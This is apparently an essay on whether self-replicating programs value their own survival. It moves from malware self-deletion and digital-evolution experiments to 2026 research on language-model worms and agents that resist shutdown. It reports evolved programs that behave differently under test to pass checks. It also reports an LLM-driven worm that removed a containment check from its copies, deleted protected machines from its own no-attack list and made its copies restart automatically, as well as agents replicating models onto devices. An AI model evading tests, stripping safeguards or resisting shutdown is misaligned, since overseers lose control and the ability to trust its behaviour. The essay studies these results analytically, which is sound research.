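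Flame, a spying program, had no fixed date for deleting itself, so its controllers had to send a command. The Register's *Flame gets suicide command* (2012), published on 7 June, reports that they had told infected machines to wipe it, apparently because of the publicity it was getting. Symantec caught the command on honeypots, decoy computers that researchers leave open to infection. SecurityWeek says this happened on a Wednesday, but IT World Canada says the controllers sent the command late the week before, so it probably went out around the beginning of June. The latest version of the removal program dated from 9 May, so someone had prepared it weeks ahead. It deleted every Flame file it could find and overwrote the disk with random characters to hide what had been there. Flame already had a removal feature, called SUICIDE, and Symantec did not know why the controllers hadn't used it.

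### The argument from self-deletion

None of the published analyses describes a conflict in Conficker between preserving itself and deleting itself. If C had attacked anti-virus programs because it valued its own continuation, an instruction to delete itself would have gone against that value, and there should be some trace of the conflict. E might have delayed its deletion, copied itself elsewhere first, or weighed the benefits of continuing against the instruction to stop. Instead, the deletion runs when the date arrives, just as the attack on a scanner runs when the scanner's name is on the list. The analysts weren't looking for inner conflict, and SRI had not finished decoding the part of C that communicated with other copies. But they had decoded the routines that shut down security programs, and those routines don't weigh one outcome against another.

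The simpler explanation is that neither the worm's resistance nor its deletion expresses a wish of the worm's. Its programmers wrote both behaviours, so their origin gives no reason to treat the resistance as the worm's own and the deletion as forced on it. If shutting down a scanner expresses a wish to live, then quitting when it detects a Ukrainian keyboard should express a wish to die.

How long a program keeps spreading may be just a setting. Securelist's *The Day The Stuxnet Died* shows this setting in Stuxnet, an eight-byte number in one of its configuration blocks. A larger number would have kept Stuxnet copying itself to USB sticks for longer, without anyone having to give it a stronger attachment to its existence or change anything else about it.

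### Cells, bees and people who sacrifice themselves

The argument fails if it assumes that anything that destroys itself places no value on existing. Living things often destroy themselves. Some cells in a human embryo destroy themselves, which separates the fingers. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually leaves her barbed sting in its skin, and the injury kills her. A mother who runs into a burning house to save her child may value her own life a great deal but value her child's life more.

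Welchia can be fooled by a false date, and she might likewise run into an empty house if a neighbour told her that the child was inside. The difference is that she goes in because of what going in would achieve. If she sees the child on the lawn, she stays outside, and if there is a ladder at the window, she takes that safer way. She would not risk her life to save an umbrella, and such limits show how much her life matters to her.

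The programs had nothing equivalent to this. Unless its authors had managed to send a replacement, E would have deleted itself on 3 May even if they had found on 2 May that they badly needed it. Welchia would have stopped in 2004 even on a machine where Blaster was still running. In terms of the flexibility test, changing what the deletion achieves does not change whether it happens. The bee is a harder case. Once the barb has caught, she cannot choose a milder defence, so her death is poor evidence about what she values. To judge whether her life matters to her, we need other evidence, such as how she behaves when she is injured or has to choose between food and safety.

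Cells and bees also make it harder to say what the "self" is. An embryo benefits when some of its cells die. A worker bee seldom has offspring, but her relatives in the hive carry many of the same genes. Conficker's self-deletions may have been similar. The installer deleted itself and left C running, and E deleted itself and left C or something like it, so one could say that a part died for the good of the whole.

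This may be a fair description of Conficker, but it doesn't fit Welchia or Flame. Every copy of Welchia on a machine with a correct clock reached 2004 within about a day of the others, so no group of copies remained to benefit. Natural selection favours a cell's death because related cells survive and pass on the tendency, but it could hardly have produced a date that ends all the copies together. A new version of Welchia appeared in February 2004 because a person released it. Flame's controllers sent its removal program to every infected machine that still contacted their servers. This benefited the controllers, who did not want anyone to study Flame.

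Self-deletion can't prove that a program values nothing. A program might value its existence and still have a deletion routine that bypasses its values, much as a patient's leg kicks when a doctor taps the knee, whatever the patient wants. Examining the deletion code more closely can't rule this out. But the routine that shuts down scanners might bypass the program's values in the same way. Someone who explains the deletion as a reflex therefore can't cite the resistance to scanners as evidence of a wish to survive, and in Conficker's case there was no other evidence.

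The contrast therefore removes a reason to believe that these programs valued their existence, but it doesn't show that no program could. It would be a much weaker reason to doubt that a program valued its existence if that program was ordered to delete itself and found a way to avoid the order that nobody had written.

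## Self-copying programs that evolved without a designer's plan

Some programs in digital evolution experiments have avoided removal in ways that nobody wrote. In these experiments, programs copy themselves with occasional errors, and the copies compete for memory or processor time. Spafford said that a programmer had made every change to the viruses of 1994, but that isn't true of these programs, so an author's intentions can't explain their protective features.

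*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) quotes Dennett's view that evolution occurs wherever there is replication, variation and competition, whatever the material. A researcher can direct digital evolution with a fitness function, a score that decides which programs reproduce, much as a breeder picks the fastest horses. Without a fitness function, programs compete for limited resources, and nobody specifies what a successful program should do.

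### Tierra

The best-known experiment without a fitness function is Tierra. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) describes writing one self-copying program by hand, called the ancestor, and putting it in an empty block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. He designed an imaginary computer to run it, partly because almost any random change to a real computer's machine code breaks the program. The imaginary computer had only 32 different instructions, and altered programs had a better chance of working on it. Ray also worried that evolved programs might escape and be hard to eradicate, and Tierra's programs can't run on any other computer.

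The ancestor is 80 instructions long and copies itself in four steps:

1. It finds the markers at its beginning and end, and subtracts one position from the other to get its size.
2. It asks the system for a free block of memory of that size.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It divides, which means that the copy gets its own processor and starts running. The ancestor then returns to step 2.

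Ray gave the ancestor no other abilities. The system introduced errors by flipping a bit at random about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and it also changed bits elsewhere in memory at a lower rate.

The ancestor's descendants filled the memory quickly, so Ray included a "reaper" that removed programs once memory was about 80% full. He told the University of Delaware's Messenger that without it the creatures "would live forever" and leave no room for new ones. New programs joined the back of a queue, and the reaper removed whichever program was at the front. A program moved forward one place when it made an error, and it could move back one place by successfully carrying out either of two difficult instructions. Older programs were generally more likely to be removed, but a program's code also affected how long it lasted.

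Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Ray traced one of them to a single flipped bit. The ancestor's copying code began with the marker 1100, and the end of the program had the marker 1110. A mutation changed the first marker into the second, so the mutant identified the start of its copying code as the end of its program. It calculated its length as 45 instructions and made a daughter of that size, which lacked the copying code.

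The daughter could not copy itself alone, but Tierra let programs read and run each other's code, though not overwrite it. When the daughter searched for copying code, the system found a neighbour's in nearby memory. The daughter ran that code to copy itself. This parasite did not directly harm the neighbour, but it competed with the neighbour for space and was quicker to copy because it was shorter.

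Other forms followed, though not always in the same run.

| Program | Instructions | How it copied itself | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite | 45 | Ran a neighbour's copying code | Became common, then declined when hosts were scarce |
| Resistant host | 79 | Used its own code | Parasites kept appearing but failed to spread |
| New parasite | 51 | Ran the resistant host's code | Coexisted with the resistant host |
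| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Used its own code and took over parasites that ran it | Drove parasites to extinction |
| Social program | 61 | Needed a similar program next to it | Came to dominate after the parasites had gone |
| Cheater | 27 | Sat between two social programs and intercepted control as it passed between them | Invaded the social programs |

The hyper-parasite had the most elaborate defense against parasites. When a parasite ran the hyper-parasite's copying code, that code kept control of the parasite's processor and replaced the location and size stored there with the hyper-parasite's own. From then on, that processor made copies of the hyper-parasite.

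The resistant hosts had a simpler defence. Dibbell (1995), in *Viruses Are Good for You*, an article for *Wired*, explains that they failed to register their location in memory, so parasites couldn't find them. He points out that Tierra's programs had arrived at parasitism and stealth, which virus writers also used. This resemblance is a good reason not to infer intention, whether the author's or the program's, from a technique alone. Washburn disguised the 1260 virus to defeat scanners, whereas nobody disguised Tierra's resistant hosts, which spread because parasites could not use them. Ray said he had not written the ancestor "with the idea that it was going to produce all this".

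Ray chose the conditions in which the programs evolved. Parasites could arise only because he let programs run each other's code, and a different rule for the reaper would have favoured different programs. But he didn't design the features that evolved, such as the hyper-parasite's counter-measure, which was not in the code he wrote.

Ray thought that computer viruses would probably never evolve in this way, because ordinary machine code breaks so easily. Mark Ludwig, a physicist who wrote about viruses, found a partial way round the problem. According to Dibbell, Ludwig published an add-on for polymorphic viruses in 1993 that let copies that escaped a scanner pass on their disguise. This is like the toy program that usually keeps its parent's sum. Ludwig planned for the disguises to evolve, so this is a less clear case of evolution without a designer's plan than Tierra, but he didn't choose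 which disguise would succeed.

### The Avida organisms that stopped copying when tested

Avida is a later system whose programs, usually called organisms, also descend from a hand-written ancestor. They get extra processor time for doing simple calculations on numbers the system supplies, which lets them copy themselves faster. Lehman and colleagues report that Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, tried to stop the organisms from getting faster.

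Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates, and improvements in copying speed would have confused the results. So whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system removed it. Ofria expected copying speeds to stay level, and at first they did, but then they began to rise again.

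He eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. They seemed not to reproduce in the test, so the system let them through, and in the main environment they copied themselves faster than their parents had. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator.

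Ofria changed the test so that its inputs varied at random, as they did in the main environment. This helped, but copying speeds still rose. The organisms did the rewarded calculations only some of the time. One that did a calculation half the time had an even chance of not doing it during the test. If it passed, it could do the calculation later and copy itself faster. Morris's one-in-seven rule also used chance to get past a defender's check, but Morris had anticipated the check. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing any organism that suddenly became faster than its ancestors.

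None of this required an organism to discover that it was being tested. Suppose that 10,000 organisms copy themselves at the same rate and that one mutant is 10% faster but happens to stop when it receives the test numbers. (The figures are invented.) Equally fast mutants without this quirk are removed. After *g* generations, the quirky mutant's descendants make up

1.1ᵍ / (1.1ᵍ + 9,999)

of the population, which passes one half after about 97 generations. An observer who saw only the later population would find thousands of organisms that all stopped copying at the right moment, though none of them had ever learned what happened to organisms that carried on.

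The episode is also a simple case of the gaming problem that Birch describes for tests of sentience. These organisms defeated a test without any knowledge of people or any human writing to imitate. They needed only a difference between the test and ordinary conditions, and a rule that removed organisms that did not respond to that difference.

### Replicators that arose from random code

Tierra and Avida each started with a program that a person had written to copy itself, so one could say that everything their organisms evolved served an aim that Ray or Avida's designers had given the first organism. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, a team mostly from Google, instead filled a computer's memory with 2¹⁷ (131,072) programs, each made of 64 random bytes. There was no fitness function, and the system never copied, added or removed a program.

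In each round, or epoch, the system paired the programs at random and did the same with every pair:

1. It joined the two programs end to end, making one program of 128 bytes.
2. It ran the joined program, which could read and overwrite any part of itself, until it ended or reached a fixed limit.
3. It split the result into two halves of 64 bytes and returned them to the population.

Most random programs do little when they run. They sometimes change a few bytes of themselves or their partner, and those changes affect later pairings. Eventually a program may appear that overwrites its partner with a copy of itself. Both copies can then do the same to their next partners.

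One replicator from the experiment uses a loop to copy itself over its partner. The language keeps track of two positions in memory, one for reading and one for writing. The reading position starts at the replicator's first byte, and the writing position starts at the far end of the partner. The loop then repeats four operations: move the writing position one place to the left, copy a byte there, move the reading position one place to the right, and go back to the start of the loop unless the next byte is zero. Because the two positions move in opposite directions, the copy comes out in reverse. But the replicator reads the same in both directions, like the word "level", so the reversed copy is identical to the original.

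Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could not search for replicators directly, because a replicator might copy only part of itself or work only with others. They looked instead for a sudden rise in a measure of complexity, defined roughly as

(variety of the individual bytes) − (compressed size per byte).

The measure is high when bytes are varied but compress well. Random bytes are varied but barely compress, so they score near zero. Thousands of copies of one program may also contain varied bytes, but they score high because they compress to a tiny fraction of their size. By this measure, replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs.

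The replicators in these runs most likely arose mainly from programs altering themselves and each other. To check whether the runs had simply started with a replicator among their random programs, the team ran 1,000 populations for only 128 epochs, and replicators took over in three. Even when the team put a working replicator into each population at the start, it took over in only 22% of runs of that length, because a single replicator is the second program in its pair half the time, and its partner may then overwrite it. About half the runs produced replicators without any random mutation, so mutation wasn't the main cause either.

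Whether replicators emerged depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, they took over in almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none appeared, even after billions of executions. Hand-written replicators did spread in SUBLEQ when the team added them, but the shortest the team could write was 60 bytes long. A variant of SUBLEQ that allowed a 25-byte replicator also produced none. The team suspects that replicators this long are too unlikely to arise by chance, but does not think length is the whole explanation.

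Protective features also evolved in another Forth experiment, in which all the code lay on one long strip of memory and processors started at random places. A processor that started partway through a replicator usually ran into an error. The replicators that evolved tended to have a long stretch of useless code in front of a short working part, which made it less likely that a processor would start in the middle of the working part. The padding also slowed copying, so its length was a compromise between protection and speed, though no program calculated it. Unlike the useless instructions in 1260, the padding had no author. It probably persisted because replicators with too little of it made fewer working copies.

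### Programs that behaved differently when tested

In 2026 Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, a group that included several of the same researchers, added a task in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They began with 524,288 (2¹⁹) programs, each made of 32 random bytes of machine code for a real processor, the Z80. They divided the programs among 32 areas and gave each area a formula to calculate, such as *n*² + *n*. Before a program could interact with a partner, the system ran it alone on three values of *n* between 0 and 15.

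A program that got all three answers right had a better chance of interacting. Its probability was

1 − 0.3 × (*k*/512),

where *k* was the average number of steps it used and 512 was the maximum. A program that got any answer wrong had a probability of 0.3. Correct answers only gave a program more opportunities to copy itself. It still needed its own code for copying, because the system never copied anything.

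Copying and problem-solving evolved together. The first successful replicators used a chain of instructions that copied two bytes at a time and filled all 32 bytes of the program, leaving no room for calculation. As they spread, the population could calculate fewer formulas. Later replicators used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which took only a few bytes. In a hand-made example with four working bytes, a random mutation hits one of those bytes only one time in eight. This helps explain why the shorter replicators eventually won even when there was no task. With a task they won sooner, because the spare bytes could hold the calculation.

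The penalty for using more steps led many programs to stop as soon as they had an answer. A program that stopped after 26 steps would interact with a probability of about 0.98, compared with 0.70 for one that ran for all 512. In a minority of runs, some programs stopped early only during the test. They could do this because the processor stored *n* in a location called register D, which always contained zero when programs interacted. Any other number in D therefore meant a test was under way.

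Some programs also skipped copying when tested. The test ran them with an empty partner that the system discarded afterwards, so copying achieved nothing and used up 32 to 46 steps. Two of the programs that Cicala and colleagues took apart had evolved so that the processor could read the same bytes in two ways. When D was zero, the program jumped to a slightly different starting point, and the processor read the bytes as the copying instruction. Otherwise, it read them as part of a different, harmless instruction. Similarly, "notable" becomes "table" if you start at the third letter.

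Unlike the Avida organisms, these programs weren't escaping removal. Skipping the copying step raised their chance of interacting by only two or three percentage points. The experimenters also chose the formulas and the penalty, so they planned what the programs should calculate and how quickly, but not how the programs would copy themselves or tell the two situations apart.

Cicala and colleagues in effect tested the flexibility of the programs that stopped early. They ran each one twice with an empty partner, changing only the number in D, and some stopped in one run but not the other. Whether they stopped depended on that number, not on whether stopping would do any good. Similarly, when the test happened to use *n* = 0, the programs that otherwise skipped copying mistakenly copied themselves into memory that the system was about to discard.

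### What makes a feature a function

If nobody designed these features, it may seem wrong to say that they are for anything. But we say that hearts are for pumping blood, and most biologists don't think that anyone designed hearts. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed an account that covers both hearts and artefacts. The function of a thing X is to do Z if

- X is there because it does Z, and
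- Z happens as a result of X's being there.

Hearts also make a thumping sound, but animals don't have hearts because of the sound, so making it isn't the heart's function. The Avida organisms had their response to the test numbers because it got them past the test, so on this account getting them past the test was the response's function.

Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample to Wright's account. A hose in a laboratory breaks and leaks a gas that knocks out the scientist before he can repair it. The break is still there because it lets out the gas, and the gas escapes because the break is there. But nobody would say that the break's function is to let out gas.

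In a 1984 book, Ruth Millikan avoids this problem by requiring a history of copying. Roughly, a feature has a function if it is a copy of earlier features that had some effect, and it exists partly because they had that effect. The break in the hose has no function on this account because it isn't a copy of earlier breaks. The response in Avida does have one, since organisms inherited it from ancestors that it had helped through the test.

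Millikan's account also explains how something can fail at its function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because pumping helped earlier hearts get reproduced. Something can also have a function it rarely performs. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though very few ever do. Similarly, when a mutation in Tierra breaks a program's copying code, that code fails at its function. A string of random bytes in the Google experiment doesn't copy itself either, but this isn't a failure, because copying was never its function.

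In one run, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced the first replicator to epoch 2,354. Its code could copy itself, but if a function depends on a history of selection, copying was not yet the code's function, because no earlier copies had succeeded by doing it. Identical code in its descendants did have that function. The first replicator is like the imaginary Swampman, whose heart would pump blood but would have no history of being selected for it. Some philosophers avoid this odd result by defining a part's function as what it now contributes to the whole system. The first replicator's code then has a function immediately, but that function no longer explains why the code is there.

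### Whether a function gives a program an interest

If selection gives a program's features functions, perhaps it also gives the program interests of its own. The best argument for this starts with plants. Drought is bad for a tree, though few people think that the tree minds. The philosopher Gary Varner explained this by saying that a plant has interests because of the biological functions of its parts. The tree's roots are for taking up water, so the tree has an interest in water. The argument then continues:

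1. A tree has interests because selection gave its parts functions.
2. Selection gave the parts of some programs functions in the same way.
3. So those programs have interests too.

The second premise is hard to reject. Lehman and colleagues argue that digital evolution can be real evolution, not just a simulation of it. If what matters is how a program's features came about, it would also be arbitrary to exclude programs because they are made of code. We also can't attribute the interest to an author, as we could with Conficker's attacks on security programs, because Ray had no use for a program that resisted parasites, and Ofria wanted to get rid of the organisms that passed his test by stopping.

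The first premise is more doubtful. Searle thinks functions always depend on an observer. It is a fact that hearts pump blood and that animals with working hearts left more offspring. But when we call a stopped heart a failure, he says, we rely on the value we place on survival and reproduction. Millikan can reply that this history is real whether or not anyone values the outcome. This defends functions well, but a fact about which ancestors left more copies doesn't obviously make anything good or bad for the descendant. A philosopher who thinks only sentient beings have interests could accept everything Millikan says and still deny that drought harms the tree.

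Even if we accept both premises, the interest may not be an interest in continuing to exist. The function of a Tierran program's copying code is to make more programs. The copies don't benefit the program, and they fill up the memory, which triggers the reaper. If a program's interests follow from its functions, a program that sat untouched in memory forever but never copied itself would be doing badly. The bark and roots of a tree have the function of keeping that particular tree alive, and living cells constantly maintain themselves. Tierra's programs have very little like this, because the system supplies their processors and prevents other programs from overwriting them.

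The argument also cannot show that a program values anything. Varner's view was useful for plants because, under it, they can have interests without caring about them. A Tierran program with interests of this sort would not care about them either, just as the tree does not.

### Lineages and individuals

Another objection is that lineages adapted in these experiments, but individual programs did not. When Ofria changed his test, the organisms that had stopped in response to the fixed numbers didn't learn to behave unpredictably. The system removed many of them, and organisms with different code, which could get past the new test, took their place. The population therefore appears to pass the flexibility test. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as part of a learning agent, and the system that adapted in Avida likewise consisted of the population together with the process of mutation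 and selection.

It is hard to see how a lineage could have an interest in its own survival. A lineage doesn't predict anything or choose between actions, and it changes only because some of its members leave more copies than others. It is also unclear which lineage would have the interest. Every program in a run of Tierra descends from the same ancestor. If they all form one lineage, it includes both parasites and their hosts, and it loses nothing when one replaces the other. If each variant is a separate lineage, a successful mutation threatens the lineage that produced it.

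The objection shows that a lineage's adaptability is not evidence that its members want to survive, but it doesn't show that they have nothing at stake. Mice fear cats because of what happened to their ancestors, yet each mouse's fear is its own. If a Tierran program had no stake in its survival merely because its lineage did the adapting, then a mouse would have no stake in its survival either.

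The mouse differs from a parasite in Tierra because it can change its own behaviour in response to danger. If a cat is sitting by one hole, the mouse can run to another, and it can learn to avoid a room where it once met a cat. The parasite can't adjust like this when hosts become scarce. It searches for copying code, finds none within reach, and searches again. Each failed search counts as an error, and errors move it towards the front of the reaper's queue. A program trying to stay in memory would have a reason to stop searching, but the parasite continues until the reaper removes it. A mutant that searched differently might survive in its place, but that would not help the parasite survive.

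## Worms that plan with a language model

In 2026 researchers built worms that use a language model to choose their next step. A language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict how text continues. When a step fails, these worms can try something else, whereas a parasite in Tierra can only repeat a failed search. The worms used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Copies of Conficker stopped changing once defenders cut them off from its creators, but a worm that carries its own model could keep revising its methods without contact with its creator.

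### The Toronto worm

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm built at the University of Toronto and three other institutions. The worm consists of a language model and a harness, ordinary software that supplies the model with information and carries out its decisions. The harness divides the work into phases, such as finding machines, gaining control of one and installing a copy there. Within a phase, it sends the model separate prompts to produce a plan, check the plan against what has already failed, choose an action and judge progress. The model dates from 2025, fits on a single graphics processor and had no extra training for the task. Guan and colleagues withheld much of the design so that nobody could rebuild the worm from their paper.

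The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each and without human help, on an isolated group of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's network. On average the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4. (The paper gives 23.1 machines as 73.8% of the network, but it is 70% of the 33 machines. The 73.8% figure matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses.) The longest chain of copies in a run averaged about five generations. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, because each machine required hundreds of calls to the model.

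The conditions were easier for the worm than on most real networks. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine, every machine could reach every other, and none ran anti-virus software. The researchers also gave the worm no way to hide or cover its tracks. It had fewer such protections than the Morris worm, although it was much more flexible.

### Obstacles that nobody had planned for

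The Morris worm kept trying the same file name after staff at Purdue blocked it, but the Toronto worm got past a comparable obstacle. On one machine, copies had to run inside a container, a closed-off environment with its own files. Guan and colleagues had forgotten to give the container a security certificate that the other machines had, so downloads failed. The worm identified the missing certificate as the cause, switched to a kind of connection that did not need it, and installed the software. Its instructions contained nothing about certificates, and the researchers could not have prepared a response to a fault they had overlooked. The episode was therefore a good, though accidental, test of the worm's flexibility.

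The model's weights stayed the same throughout. The worm adapted because the harness included the results of earlier actions in the model's next input. Kenton and colleagues had allowed for this kind of adaptation without retraining.

Some of the flexibility came from the software around the model, though. The model tended to persist with approaches that could not work, so the researchers wrote rules that counted failures and forced a change of approach. The worm also gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines by exploiting weaknesses that became public after the model's training ended. It used published information that the researchers had put in a library for it to consult.

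Repetition accounts for some of the worm's success too. An attempt to take control of a machine worked 44% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of *n* would succeed would be

1 − 0.56ⁿ,

which is 82% after three attempts, even if none of them learned anything from the others. Real attempts weren't independent, since some machines defeated the worm again and again. But someone who saw only that the worm eventually got in could not tell whether it had revised its plan or just been luckier. The certificate episode is better evidence of adaptation because the response fitted the fault.

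### Repairing a copy and caring about continuing

Other episodes look more like self-preservation. Guan and colleagues had built in a check to prevent anyone from accidentally starting the worm outside the laboratory. In early experiments the check misfired on two operating systems, and new copies there shut down as soon as they started. On several occasions the parent copy read the error message, found the check in the failed copy's source code, removed it and tried again successfully. (The barriers that kept the worm inside the laboratory were on a part of the system it could not reach, and they held.)

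In two other runs, a copy took steps to keep its offspring running. One registered the new copy with the machine's service manager, as an administrator might do for a web server, so that the machine would restart it if someone stopped it. The other set up a scheduled task that kept relaunching the new copy. The researchers had not asked for either step.

In all these cases the parent was acting on a different copy and was in no danger itself, so this was not self-preservation if the self is the running process. If the self is the whole line of copies, the behaviour was survival-like, but the worm's assignment explains it. The worm's objective was to take over as many machines as possible, and a copy that won't start can't take over any. Guan and colleagues suggest that the worm inferred the value of automatic restarts from the general objective of keeping a copy in operation, and they say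 that no explicit prompt encouraged this. An assigned objective can lead to behaviour that no prompt mentions, because people who assign an objective rarely list everything that would help to achieve it.

A technician installing a program on every computer in an office would do much the same. She would read the error messages, remove a faulty check and set the program to restart after a crash. She might work hard at this and lose all interest in the program once the job was done. Language models learn from text that includes a lot of advice on this kind of work, so the repairs are good evidence that the worm could install software but weak evidence that it cared about anything beyond the installation.

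The worm also edited a restriction on its own behaviour, a list in its source code of machines it must not attack, such as those the researchers might use for monitoring. At various points it found the list and deleted the address of the machine it was about to target. This removed an obstacle to one more infection but did not help any copy last longer. The researchers had supplied the worm's objective, but they had not planned everything it did, since they wrote the list to prevent such attacks.

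The worm probably had running copies of itself as one of its goals, since the model had a description of that outcome and chose actions to bring it about. Dennett would have more reason to attribute a desire to this worm than to any of the earlier ones. Someone who assumes that it wants to spread can predict that it will look for a way around a new obstacle, and they could not tell what it will try from the harness's code alone. But this is a reason to attribute a desire to spread, and the worm might want to spread without wanting to last.

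An experimenter could separate the goal of surviving from the goal of spreading by telling the worm to infect five machines and then delete every copy, including itself. If survival mattered only as a means of spreading, the worm should stop protecting its copies once it had infected the fifth machine. The experimenter could also let a copy infect two more machines in exchange for its own deletion, which it should accept if survival mattered only for spreading. Guan and colleagues tried neither test, because they wanted to know whether a worm that plans with a language model could spread at all. Experiments in which language-model agents face shutdown come closer to such a test.

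In one run, which the researchers excluded from their results, a copy of the worm survived by accident. They had mistakenly packed the network's administrative passwords with the worm, which found them, shared them among its copies and spread very quickly. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one. It still had the passwords, and it soon filled much of the network again. A count of infected machines would show this recovery, but not that it happened because the researchers had missed a copy.

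### When the copier and the copied differ

In October, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported on whether AI models could replicate without a data centre. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the company's researchers divided one model among 15 cheap Android TV boxes. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second, so a 100-word answer of about 130 tokens would take more than five minutes. In another test, a small model got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

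The main experiment used eight machines in a data centre that imitated Android devices, each with an entry point that the researchers had deliberately left open. An agent had to move from one machine to the next and set up a working language model on each. With GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, the agent did this on all eight machines in four of five trials and on seven in the fifth. GLM-5.2 was far too large for these machines, so it ran on a separate server, and the agent installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another company with about a hundredth as many parameters.

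Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, had reported a similar separation in May. In their experiments at Palisade Research, a non-profit group, Qwen models broke into machines and installed copies of their own weights. Other models also broke into machines but installed Qwen's weights rather than their own.

| Experiment | Model that planned | What it installed | Result |
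|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues, main runs | An open-weight model on shared processors | The worm's program without the model | 20.4 of 33 machines on average |
| Guan and colleagues, separate test | The same model | The program and the model | 68.8% of 32 attempts |
| Air and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | Its own weights and harness | 33% of attempts |
| Air and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's weights and a harness | 81% of attempts |
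| Anthropic | GLM-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | All eight machines in four of five trials |

The groups' success rates can't be compared because their tasks differed. In the main Toronto runs, the researchers served the model from a shared pool because they had only 30 graphics processors for several simultaneous networks. The worm's copies on the 33 machines therefore all relied on a model that the worm had not copied.

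The figures from Air and colleagues show that a model given the task will carry out the whole procedure even when doing so doesn't help it continue. They don't test whether models try harder with their own weights than with another model's, as we might expect if models copied themselves because they wanted to continue. Claude Opus 4.6 is more capable than Qwen3.6-27B and may simply have been better at the task.

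It is also hard to say what replicated itself in Anthropic's experiment. GLM-5.2 did not, because it stayed on the server. The agent's files moved from machine to machine, but they depended on the server to plan the next move. If the server and all eight machines count as a single system, that system grew but did not reproduce. It would resemble the Xerox worm, except that the Xerox worm could replace any segment it lost, and this system could not have replaced GLM-5.2.

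A large model could still preserve itself by installing smaller models on TV boxes, if they earned the money to pay for its server. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes Anthropic's suggestion that a worm might sell the use of its model online to cover its running costs. But in the experiment, the researchers provided GLM-5.2's server, and nothing suggests that the server would have stopped if the model had never installed a Llama.

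### Objections to the word "self-replicating"

Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, calls the term "somewhat of a misnomer" in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*. An ordinary worm puts an exact copy of its code on each new machine and runs it. Anthropic's researchers split a model into pieces across several devices, and Bailey thinks a real AI botnet would probably install on each device only a small program that took instructions from elsewhere in the network.

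Metamorphic viruses replicate without ever making exact copies, so his requirement of an exact copy is too strict. Splitting the model does not rule out replication either, since a set of pieces that produced another complete set would have reproduced. A better reason to avoid the word is that the installed models could not continue the process. Tom's Hardware reports that no other open-weight model in the tests completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that stronger models than GLM-5.2 also succeeded, but only in simplified tests with some security steps removed. The word fits the Toronto worm better, because in the separate test it installed both its program and the model that directed it.

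Bailey also questions how much is new. Mirai, a 2016 botnet, ran on routers and cameras with several kinds of processor, but people had to adapt it to each kind. A language model might make those adaptations itself, though he does not think Anthropic demonstrated this "in a compelling way", partly because breaking into the test machines was trivial. The Toronto runs are stronger evidence, since the worm had to break in through many different weaknesses.

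According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), an AFP report, Anthropic's researchers say their estimate of how far such a worm could spread is rough because they based it on one type of gadget and one earlier botnet. They expect one to take days to copy itself. They predict that small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026, but only if the models keep improving at their past rate. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois told AFP that the findings were unsurprising and that nobody had independently verified them.

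One of Anthropic's results is more directly relevant to what a worm might preserve. 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*, a Bulgarian news report, reports that when new copies received records of their predecessors' actions, their success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. One copy's experience improved another's performance without any change to the weights, whereas in Tierra a parasite that failed to find a host left nothing that could help the next one.

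The notes might outlast the model. In *personality self replicators*, a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong, a commenter distinguishes a model's weights from the character it adopts, the conversation it is having and the software around it. The commenter thinks a replicating character could change models almost as easily as it changes its prompt. TechRadar reports that Anthropic has considered a similar worm that would host no model and use stolen accounts with commercial AI companies. If one company closed its account, the worm could send its notes to another company's model. The new model would learn from the notes what the old one had been doing, and could carry on the work without regarding the old model's end as its own.

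## Language-model agents that resist being shut down

The Welchia worm carried a message about its own removal, but its author wrote the message and the worm never used it. A language-model agent can write such a message itself. It can also read a notice that someone is about to switch it off, work out what this means for its current job, and act on the answer. It is therefore the first program discussed so far that might pass the tests for a self-model and for representing an end, at least in words. Since 2024, several groups have told agents that a shutdown was coming, and some of the agents interfered with it. Researchers call this behaviour shutdown resistance, whatever its cause.

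### Why a task gives an agent a reason to stay on

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) traces the prediction that AI systems would resist being shut down to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, written before language-model agents existed. Omohundro argued from economic theory that almost any efficient goal-directed system would try to avoid being switched off, because a system that is off makes no further progress towards its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated the idea as instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means, including staying in operation. For example, a chess computer whose only goal is to win has a reason to stay on until the game is over.

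The argument favours continuing only when

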